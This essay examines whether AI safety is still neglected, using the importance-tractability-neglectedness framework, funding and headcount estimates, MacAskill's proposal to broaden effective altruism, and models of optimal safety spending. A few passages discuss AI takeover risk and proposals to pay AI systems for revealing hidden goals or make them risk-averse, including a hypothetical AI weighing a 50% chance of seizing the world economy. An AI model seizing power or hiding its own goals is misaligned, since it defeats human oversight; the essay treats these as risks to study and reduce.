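# Is AI safety still neglected? Growing attention to AI risk since 2023 and its effect on altruistic priorities

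## Neglectedness and how it is used to compare causes

Effective altruism is a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Much of the movement's thinking goes into choosing between causes, such as global health, farmed animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety, which is work meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many effective altruists have long ranked AI safety at or near the top because they thought advanced AI might do enormous harm and saw that hardly anyone was working to prevent it.

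The observation that few people worked on the problem is a claim about neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem already receives. Such a claim can go out of date because other people come to agree that the problem matters. Since 2023, governments, AI companies, large donors and the public have all taken up the subject to some degree, so effective altruists now debate whether AI safety is still neglected and, if it isn't, where their money and labour should go.

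### Why size alone does not settle it

Someone who gives $1,000 to cancer research controls only what that $1,000 adds, which depends heavily on what others already fund. The good done by one more dollar or worker, given what others already do, is called marginal impact, and it can differ greatly from the size of the problem.

Most donors don't start with neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes philanthropists picking causes because they are familiar, emotionally meaningful or in the news. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), thinks the choice of cause matters more than anything a donor does afterwards. In one of its examples, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million.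 Per death, cancer research gets about twelve times as much. That gap is a good reason to check whether the next dollar would achieve more in tuberculosis research, though it doesn't prove that it would, since cancer researchers might have better leads.

Additional funding for a cause can also achieve much less than the cause's average effectiveness suggests. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, gives the example of childhood vaccines in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Mass immunisation is extremely effective, so governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, and a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

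### The three-factor formula

Effective altruists usually compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the wiki of the movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted that version under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness:

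(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved. Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, which leaves the good done per extra dollar, or marginal impact. For someone choosing a career, the unit is an extra year of work instead of an extra dollar.

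The neglectedness term is one divided by the resources now going to a problem, because an extra dollar raises a total of R dollars by the fraction 1/R. If a problem already receives $100, one more dollar is a 1% increase. If it receives $1 million, one more dollar is a 0.0001% increase. At least on paper, calculating neglectedness only requires counting those resources, while scale and solvability require difficult judgements about the future.

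Neglectedness carries so much weight in practice partly because causes differ enormously in the resources they get. 80,000 Hours puts global health at about $300 billion a year and work against factory farming at under $100 million, a more than thousandfold difference. Solvability may vary much less. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, takes as a baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and few solvable problems seem that hard. A problem ten times more solvable would be solved by a single doubling, which is also rare. So the solvability of most problems worth considering should lie within a factor of 100, unless nobody has any plan of attack (Kwa's example is teleportation) or returns follow some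 unusual pattern. If that's right, differences in priority between causes come mostly from scale and neglectedness.

However, 80,000 Hours warns that the way a problem's boundaries are drawn can change its score. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and anyone who measures the scale of a broad problem but counts only the workers on a narrow one will make the problem look more pressing than it is. Indirect effort also complicates the count. Very little money goes explicitly to preventing ageing, for example, but most of the progress on it probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours suggests counting only direct effort under neglectedness and letting indirect effort show up as lower solvability, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.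 This works if whoever does the scoring remembers to adjust solvability.

### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

Additional money in a field usually has diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks these returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. The impact of an additional dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending.

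In a hypothetical example, two diseases each threaten 100,000 lives, so solving 1% of either saves 1,000. They are equally solvable, in that a 1% increase in funding for either solves 0.1% of the problem. They differ only in their current funding, which is $10 million a year for disease A and $100 million for disease B. A donor has $100,000 to give.

A $100,000 donation to cause A increases its funding by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and saves 100 lives. The same donation to cause B, which already has ten times as much funding, increases its funding by 0.1%, solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 10 lives. Saving a life therefore costs $10,000 through B, compared with $1,000 through A.

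Now suppose other donors notice and A's budget grows. Under logarithmic returns, going from $10 million to $20 million solves about 7% of the problem. The next 7% costs another $20 million and the 7% after that costs $40 million. By the time A's budget reaches $100 million, a further $100,000 saves ten lives there too, and the donor has no reason to prefer it to B. Nothing has gone wrong with A in the meantime, and most of the problem is still unsolved. It has just lost its advantage. (Had B threatened a million lives to begin with, the two would have been level from the start, which is why heavy funding doesn't rule a cause out.)

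In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt derives the logarithmic curve from a simple model. A field is a large collection of separate problems, some needing one unit of work, some ten, some a hundred. The model assumes that there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. If people start with the easiest, clearing the ten-unit problems takes ten times as much work as clearing the one-unit problems and yields about the same benefit. The hundred-unit problems take ten times as much work again. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about the same benefit, which is what logarithmic returns means.

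Researchers can't always tell easy problems from hard ones, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled people working on all the problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of what it had been after 200. Logarithmic returns would have made it a fifth, which is close enough for most purposes. The approximation gets worse near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails where one discovery is worth far more than all the others. AI safety was a very young field when altruists began reasoning about it this way, so they were using the approximation at a stage where Cotton-Barratt trusted it least.

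### AI safety in 2022

By headcount, few causes looked as neglected as AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it now thinks a few thousand work on major AI risks (*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*). In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised the figure to the equivalent of 400 people working full time, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Hilton averaged three estimates that differed considerably, and excluded people who were still training or whose work affected the risk only indirectly.

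The change from 300 to 400 people reflected a better estimate, not growth, and Hilton doubted that it mattered for anyone's decisions. Under the formula, it lowers neglectedness by a quarter, which is trivial when causes differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists two other counts of full-time technical researchers, one of 100 to 200 and one of about 150, and gives its own 2022 total of 400 people, 300 of them technical. McAleese later rebuilt the data for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the figures for past years went up. A reader pointed out that the 2016 estimate had risen from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. Part of the increase came from adding organisations the earlier count had missed, and part was an artefact, because the new model assumes each organisation has had its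 present staff since it was founded. The 2022 estimates are probably not precise enough to support more than "a few hundred people".

### Rockwell's question and three meanings of "neglected"

By mid-2023, some effective altruists had started to doubt that AI safety was still neglected. In a question posted on the EA Forum on 16 June, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Rockwell (2023) reported hearing informed people suggest that AI safety was no longer neglected, or soon wouldn't be, and equally informed people disagree. Rockwell asked for a shared picture, or a metric, of what "no longer neglected" would mean.

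In the replies, Thomas Larsen guessed that about $200 million had gone to AI safety in 2022, perhaps half of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its associated donors, who were no longer a source of funding by the end of that year. Others wanted to include part of the spending on building the wider community, which brought the total to around $300 million. 80,000 Hours puts spending on global health at $300 billion, so the neglectedness term is about a thousand times larger for AI safety. Anyone who thought the two problems were comparable in scale and solvability would need little else to favor AI safety.

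Replies differed on what would show that AI safety is no longer neglected. Jackson Wagner's benchmark was the global effort against climate change, or the American military, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands of people working on strategy and laws, and many more working on specific technologies. Carl Shulman distrusted media attention as a sign. He wanted to see more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and governments putting it ahead of competing goals. His example was Covid-19, after which Congress still rejected a pandemic prevention plan that he thought was pretty good. Someone else proposed that AI safety would stop being neglected once good solutions were on their way. Eli Rose objected that this describes the chance of success, and that "neglected" should refer only to the amount of resources.

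Even with that settled, "neglected" has at least three meanings, and people slide between them.

Neglectedness can mean that a problem gets few resources in absolute terms. The formula uses this sense, and a headcount measures it directly. A problem with a dozen people working on it is neglected in this sense even if it doesn't need any more.

Neglectedness can mean that a problem gets less support than it deserves. Coefficient Giving, in *Cause Selection*, an older page from when it was called Open Philanthropy, asks whether important aspects of a cause "receive little support relative to their importance". Answering that with a headcount requires a view of how many people would be enough. When Hilton published the figure of 400, a reader named Sanjay asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted it to grow to 500 or 500,000, and said that the organisation's published case for working on the problem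 left this unclear.

"Neglected" can also mean that a problem receives so little effort that an altruist should prioritize it by default. Wagner suspected that people in Rockwell's conversations had this sense in mind, and meant that AI safety now received enough effort that working on it was no longer automatically the best option regardless of a person's skills. Whether that is true also depends on the state of all the other causes.

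In another reply, a commenter called Linch assumed that spending against the worst biological risks was about $1 billion a year and asked when AI safety would lose its lead over them. If AI safety is ten times as important and solvable, taking the two factors together, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. If it is 100 times as important and solvable, that happens at $100 billion. AI safety could therefore lose its automatic first place while still receiving little money by global standards, since Linch noted that the world probably spends more than $10 billion a year on ice cream.

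None of the three is quite what an altruist ultimately wants to know. Oesterheld (2020) points out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that counts of people and dollars matter only as stand-ins for what added resources would achieve, and that translating one into the other is difficult. 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a problem's favour only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to the people it would harm. It believes society gives little weight to future generations, which is largely why it saw the shortage of AI safety workers as an opportunity rather than a warning. Coefficient Giving says outright that it may fund work on a cause that isn't neglected if the cause is important enough.

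Much of the later argument depends on which meaning of neglectedness a writer has in mind. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urges the movement to expand well beyond traditional AI safety into other problems that advanced AI will raise, such as the welfare of AI systems. 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that far fewer people are working on the most important challenges from AI than the stakes warrant. A reader could accept both claims, because a field can be badly short of people and still not be the best place for the next altruist to work.

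## The view that AI safety is well enough served for altruists to move on

In October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the next effective altruist who worries about advanced AI will generally do more good outside AI safety than in it. MacAskill co-founded several of the effective altruism movement's main organisations, including 80,000 Hours, and now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AI far more capable than people. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert human, and more cheaply.

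MacAskill's claim is about marginal impact. He still considers AI safety a priority and doesn't tell the people already in it to leave. He calls his position a "third way" because he had met two other reactions to the growth of AI safety. Some people think effective altruism has done its job and can fade, and others want it to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He wants the movement to take on the whole problem of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, and he thinks AI safety is only part of that.

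### Pay and training

AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum, and AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups on campuses. Newcomers can train through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, or through other fellowships. Some employers also pay extremely well. MacAskill says that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year, including equity, in a high-status job with clever colleagues. Public campaigners earn much less and receive far more hate.

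The pay matters because many capable people will want a prestigious job at $1 million a year for non-altruistic reasons, so an altruist who takes it may mostly displace the next candidate. Where there are no jobs and no training, nobody else is about to do the work. MacAskill describes the pipeline for many of the other problems as almost nonexistent. He also thinks that those problems, taken together, matter at least as much as biological risk and technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He gives no headcount for any of them, so the size of the gap rests on his judgement.

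Not all AI safety work is highly paid, either. Commenting on Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), Ben West wrote that effective altruists usually seem to make up less than a quarter of trust and safety teams at the leading AI companies, but made up more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest AI safety projects he had worked on. This is one person's experience, but if it's typical, the salary argument works for company jobs and much less well for the rest of the field.

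MacAskill also says colleagues told him that even within AI safety, effective altruists tend to be far more useful than other researchers, because they look for important work that almost nobody is doing. If so, AI safety would lose more when they leave than if the same number of other researchers left, which slightly weakens his argument.

### The areas on his list

MacAskill keeps the movement's present causes: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work on the movement itself. He adds eleven more:

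- **AI character**: how AI systems should behave when their instructions leave them room, and whether they should simply obey or have some virtues of their own.
- **AI welfare, or digital minds**: whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how to treat them if they do.
- **Economic and political rights of AIs**: whether AI systems should be able to own things, make contracts or have a say in politics.
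- **Persuasion and epistemic disruption**: AI that manipulates people, or makes it harder for a society to work out what is true.
- **AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination**: tools that help people forecast, deliberate and reach agreements.
- **AI-enabled coups**: a person or small group using AI to seize power.
- **Democracy preservation**: keeping elections, courts and other checks on power working as AI spreads.
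- **Gradual disempowerment**: people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, government and culture, without any sudden takeover.
- **Space governance**: who may claim and use resources beyond Earth.
- **S-risks**: futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale.
- **Macrostrategy**: research into which large developments matter most and what to do about them first.

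The list is illustrative and in no particular order, and he doesn't want every area to get equal weight. In reply to a comment, he said that some areas might turn out to be disappointing, though he was confident that others wouldn't.

He would like about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly outside the classic causes (which for him include AI safety and biological risk), rising to 30% or more over time. He would like at least half to keep in mind that they might make the same move in a few years. The new areas would also make up 30% or more of the movement's teaching material, and the transition to AGI might make up half of its public debate online. All these figures are his rough guesses.

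Much of the case for the individual areas comes from an earlier paper, *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). It argues that rapid AI-driven progress would bring "grand challenges", including AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings who matter morally. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, so some of the work has to happen now.

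AI character has since become a leading priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that the people in charge of AI character at most AI companies had been reacting to the systems in front of them, and that very little thought had gone into how AI characters will play out when many systems interact over long periods. Wiblin, the interviewer, also published excerpts in which MacAskill compares shaping AI character to choosing a personality for the entire world's workforce, including the advisers to heads of state. A handful of people at a few companies now make that choice.

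### Few places to work yet

MacAskill's biggest caution about his own proposal is that the new areas have much less capacity to absorb people than AI safety, with no thriving set of organisations and fellowships to join. He expects a period in which people discuss the problems a lot, a few do the early research or build the organisations, and most pursue other careers with the aim of switching later. The situation reminds him of work on AI takeover and biological risk around 2014.

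That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI safety still had only a few hundred people eight years after 2014. If the new areas grow at the same pace, they will reach that size around 2033, and MacAskill thinks AI could transform the world within about ten years. They may grow faster, since AI gets far more attention now, and funding may not limit them much. Eli Rose, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, commented that his team was open to funding more of these topics than it received applications for.

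MacAskill also notes that AI safety researchers take time to train. A typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs about three years to start contributing, which means 2028 at the earliest. On his median forecast, that leaves a few years of useful work before AGI, or almost none if AGI comes sooner. Many of the other problems will still need work after alignment has either been solved or failed. He admits that this argument isn't yet decisive, and that AI safety recruitment is booming, an opportunity student groups would miss if they turned to other problems.

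A commenter called cb agreed that the new areas are about as important as AI safety but wouldn't send the marginal person into them. cb argued that with little mentorship and weak feedback, people could easily achieve nothing, or do harm by setting a young field off in a bad direction. The wise and careful people who might cope with these conditions are also, in cb's view, the ones who could do the most valuable work in AI safety. cb also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. The practical advice from cb and MacAskill is fairly similar, since both would have most people wait a few years and move if good openings appear.

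Adding people might not help even in areas where very few work. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, said he probably wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in all these areas if the newcomers all leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. He thought they could warp the discussion even if each of them was reasonable. The neglectedness formula treats extra workers as interchangeable, which is a poor approximation in a field of a few dozen people.

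By March 2026 Forethought had more specific suggestions. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2026) describes eight. One is an independent organisation that would test whether AI systems follow their developers' published rules for behaviour. Another would collect training data and build benchmarks to make AI better at big-picture strategy. Five of the eight require someone to found an organisation, institute or coalition first, so there was still a shortage of places to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say they are much less confident that space governance matters now, because space might become relevant only late in the transition.

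### If AI takeover is very likely

Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely can accept most of this and still see little reason to move on from AI safety. If AI systems will probably seize control, who owns the asteroids seems unimportant. MacAskill concedes that his case might seem very weak to such a reader. His only reply in the post is that he has spoken to people who rate the risk much higher than he does and who agree, to varying degrees, that the other areas matter.

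The philosopher Toby Ord gave a better reply in the comments. Suppose there's a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that even if it doesn't, people squander most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Eliminating either risk raises that to 10%, but halving both raises it to about 30%. MacAskill answered that he was thinking of someone less pessimistic about the second problem, who expects people to squander half of the future's value in other ways. The table shows both cases and adds the effect of halving each risk on its own.

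| | Share of a near-best future, if other failures cost 90% | Share of a near-best future, if other failures cost 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1% | 5% |
| Eliminate takeover risk | 10% | 50% |
| Halve takeover risk only | 5.5% | 27.5% |
| Halve other failures only | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Halve both | 30% | 41% |

MacAskill argues that a mixed strategy still looks good, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one. That's true, but the next worker can make only a small difference to either problem. With his numbers, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds half a point of value, while cutting the other losses by one point adds a tenth of a point. Work on the other areas therefore has to be five times as productive to add the same value.

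Additional work might do more good in the other areas. Under logarithmic returns, and if the two kinds of problem are equally solvable, it will whenever takeover work has more than five times as many people. For someone who puts takeover at 99%, the required ratio is fifty. A high estimate of takeover risk therefore doesn't settle the matter, but it does raise how neglected the other areas must be, so the missing headcounts are a real gap in MacAskill's case.

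RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, rejected the second problem. He thinks that once AI far surpasses humans, people will no longer control the future, for good or ill. He expects the future to be either close to the best possible or almost worthless. On that view, preserving democracy or improving human reasoning is worth doing only if it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely. Ord had said that a high risk of takeover defeats MacAskill's argument only with an extra assumption, such as that an AI which doesn't take over will solve our other problems. RobertM came close to making that assumption. Caleb Parikh replied that additional work on coups, persuasion and democracy would probably do more than additional alignment research to help people get through the transition. He would find RobertM's view more compelling if AI were going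 to become superhuman before it could usefully help people. Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be a period when AI is powerful but people are still in charge.

Some of MacAskill's 2026 proposals would suit a reader who cares only about AI takeover. One is to offer AI systems payment for revealing any goals of their own. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also proposed training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. Wiblin's excerpts give the example of an AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values each extra dollar equally, it will turn down any offer below $500 trillion. A risk-averse AI might accept a modest sum it could count on, much as people in rich democracies rarely join rebellions because they have a lot to lose. But the AI would need to believe that people will pay, and no legal system yet enforces such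 a promise.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, thought some of these problems probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a decades-long pause in AI development. For instance, AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, and philosophers have made slow progress on that. He feared that a new movement would tie people's jobs and status to supposed solutions, making a pause harder to win. MacAskill favours slowing AI down but thinks the first months of delay are worth the most. If the value of delay is logarithmic, stretching the critical period from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. Dai replied that if several problems must all go right, solving only some of them is worth little, so short delays may achieve less than MacAskill expects. In April 2026, Michael Dickens asked why preparing for a pause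 wasn't among the top priorities, given that MacAskill supports one.

### Letting effective altruism fade

MacAskill encountered the view that effective altruism is a "legacy movement" mostly among people deeply involved in AI safety. In his charitable version, people used the movement's exploratory tools to discover how crucial AI would be about ten years before everyone else, which gave them a very useful head start. On this view, they have now found the key issue of the time and can get on with working on it.

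Claire Zabel made a practical version of the case in 2022. She urged people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk itself and less about effective altruism, because a person doesn't need an unusual moral philosophy to want to avoid a catastrophe. Wiblin put a similar challenge to MacAskill in the 80,000 Hours interview. The challenge was that someone who just wants their children to live in a decent world has no need to adopt a name associated with the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and with projects many people find odd, such as shrimp welfare. cb recalled that the AI safety group at university had been more serious than the effective altruism group, whose members tended to like discussing ideas without acting on them.

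MacAskill readily gives up the effective altruism label, but he wants to keep the habit of asking what matters most and changing course when the answer changes. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks women should vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette, and that the best outcome would be for the idea of effective altruism to feel quaint. Zabel now agrees that the retreat from effective altruism has gone too far, though she says most people who stopped talking about effective altruism still hold its values and are busy doing the work.

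The "legacy" view depends on whether exploration is finished. Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, thinks it plainly isn't. She compares work on AI to a start-up still trying out products, which more money and staff won't help much until it finds one that works. Worries about people using AI to grab power, for example, surfaced only recently. Rose replied that this kind of thinking would be "done" only if people had already found every consideration that will matter before AI makes human workers obsolete.

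The movement isn't shrinking by the usual measures either. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that new pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities, fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023 but have since grown by 20% to 30% a year. He thought money going to effective charities had risen from about $1.2 or $1.3 billion to perhaps $1.8 billion in the latest year, although Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for a large part of that.

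### Returning to global health and animal welfare

People who want effective altruism to return to its older causes have a different complaint, that ordinary members must take too much about AI safety on trust. A commenter called idea21 argued that the field is so technical, and has so little scientific consensus, that members must rely on their leaders' brilliance and can't check whether the work succeeds. The commenter contrasted this with aid to poor countries, where members can see that people suffer avoidably and that a little money from rich countries would help.

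Nick Laing, who liked MacAskill's proposal on the whole, objected to judging the movement by its supply of new ideas. He pointed to its results, including progress against factory farming and a record $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He noted that most of the world's biggest charities are more than 50 years old, and that people who keep moving to the next cause may throw away skills and influence that took years to build.

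Some also doubt that AGI is close. In *I am sad*, a disillusioned poster on the EA Forum says a movement for effective charity became a community for talking about AGI, and expects it to lose credibility as the years pass without AGI. Another commenter, Yarrow, put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, partly because AI systems were so bad at carrying out tasks on a computer. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this part of the case is weaker than it was in 2025. The arguments about trust and accumulated skill don't depend on AGI being far away.

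MacAskill answered Laing that effective altruism is about doing the most good, which is a higher bar than doing a lot of good. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the past couple of centuries, and would be very surprised if the right priorities before that change were still right during it. He accepts that he may be wrong about the speed. If AI still hasn't overtaken people after ten years and investment in it has grown as far as it can, he thinks the chance of AI doing so in any given year will drop a lot, and he wants a movement that would still be useful then. He regards his own focus on AGI as a plan for the next five years.

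## The view that AI safety is still neglected for its size

MacAskill compares AI safety with the other problems that advanced AI will bring, and it looks well staffed next to digital minds or space governance. People who still call AI safety neglected usually compare the size of the field with the size of the danger. A field of a few hundred people can grow tenfold and still be far too small for a problem that might kill everyone.

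### Climate change and defence as benchmarks

In the 2023 discussion that Rockwell started, Jackson Wagner's benchmark was climate change or the American military. Wagner expected to see both hundreds of billions of dollars and many people helping who don't think of themselves as altruists. An engineer who makes solar panels more efficient, for example, helps the climate whatever their reason for taking the job. Wagner also wanted backup options, such as geoengineering for the climate, and a world at least plausibly on track to cope. The spending didn't have to be efficient, and Wagner assumed that some of what America spends on deterring an invasion of Taiwan is misdirected.

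AI safety now has some jobs that people would take for the salary alone, but its budget is far below Wagner's benchmark. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Government and business spending widens the gap. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, or roughly $190 billion to $370 billion a year.

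Wagner's benchmark describes a society that takes a problem seriously. Carl Shulman warned in the same discussion that this requires more than media attention. Wagner didn't argue that climate change gets the right amount of money, or that AI safety could use as much. Someone choosing where to work next might have good reason to pick another cause long before AI safety reaches that benchmark.

### Break-even with biosecurity

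Linch's break-even calculation, from the same discussion, is more useful for that choice. Linch calculated that if AI safety is ten times as important and solvable as biosecurity, it would lose its lead once its funding reached $10 billion a year. The calculation assumes that about $1 billion a year is spent on the worst biological risks, a "quality-adjusted" figure that gives less weight to money with little bearing on those risks. AI safety was getting about $300 million a year at the time.

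AI safety has much more money now. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026. This is only a rough figure for AI safety because $1 billion of it is Coefficient Giving's allocation for catastrophic risks in general, some grants may be counted twice, and the list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend themselves. The table shows how many times as much good an extra dollar does in AI safety as in biosecurity, using Linch's $1 billion for biosecurity again and assuming logarithmic returns.

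| Importance × solvability of AI safety, relative to biosecurity | Break-even AI safety budget | Advantage of AI safety at $300 million (2022) | Advantage of AI safety at $1.85 billion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1 billion | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | $3 billion | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | $10 billion | 33 | 5 |
| 100 times | $100 billion | 330 | 54 |

In 2022, a donor who thought AI safety and biosecurity were equally important and equally solvable should have preferred AI safety by more than three to one. That donor should now prefer biosecurity. AI safety is still the better choice for anyone who rates its combined importance and solvability at more than about twice that of biosecurity, and most people who ranked AI safety first favored it by much more than that.

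Linch also thought that, at a tenfold ratio, a generally talented person with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should choose biosecurity once AI safety reached $1 billion. This conclusion seems hasty. At $1 billion, an extra unit of work would still do ten times as much good in AI safety, so the person would need to be about ten times as productive in biosecurity. At today's funding, they would need to be about five times as productive, which still seems large for a moderate advantage.

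The ratio is very uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, some researchers put the chance of a biological catastrophe causing human extinction within a century at more than 1 in 10,000, and potentially as high as 1 in 100. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Using the 5% figure and assuming both problems are equally solvable, AI safety is between 5 and 500 times as important, and break-even is between $5 billion and $500 billion a year. Linch looked into the arguments for a ratio far above 100 and didn't find them convincing.

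The biosecurity budget is nearly as hard to estimate. American biodefence spending alone has grown from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion. If all of that counted, AI safety spending would have to reach $270 billion to break even at a tenfold ratio. Most of it probably shouldn't count, because people who focus on the worst risks do whole categories of work that the rest of the world doesn't try, as Shulman pointed out. If only $200 million a year went to such work, AI safety would already be close to break-even at that ratio.

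Linch warned that neither side of the comparison will stay still, and AI is one reason. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and forecasters expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. AI systems reached some of those capabilities within months. If the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics rose in step, a tenfold ratio would shrink to twofold, and the two causes would be about level today. (Some of the best biosecurity work might then consist of making AI systems safer, so the line between the causes would matter less.)

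### Jones's model of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) works out what a society should be willing to pay. His argument does not depend on concern for future generations. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which means they will approve a safety rule if it costs less than that for each death it is expected to prevent. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

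What a society should actually spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In the model, a representative person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. A single catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of a period lasting about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and βV is the discounted value of the life still to come. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

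s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model's baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which lowers the total risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. These are pessimistic assumptions about what money can do, yet Jones still calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

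Changing one input at a time moves optimal spending between 5.9% of GDP, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, when people also care about a future population the size of today's. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it.

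However, the baseline result doesn't fit the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $88,000 per person at the $56,000 of annual consumption that Jones uses. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet people in the model pay more than twice that to remove two thirds of it. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, while the model counts the sacrifice as if it lasted one year but includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending.

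If the lost consumption counts for all ten years, the first dollar of baseline spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. With the other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the best policy is to spend about 8% of GDP a year. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can therefore still justify a very large budget, but only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed, the spending is more effective, or future people are given some weight. The 5% figure is also open to dispute. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the survey's questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

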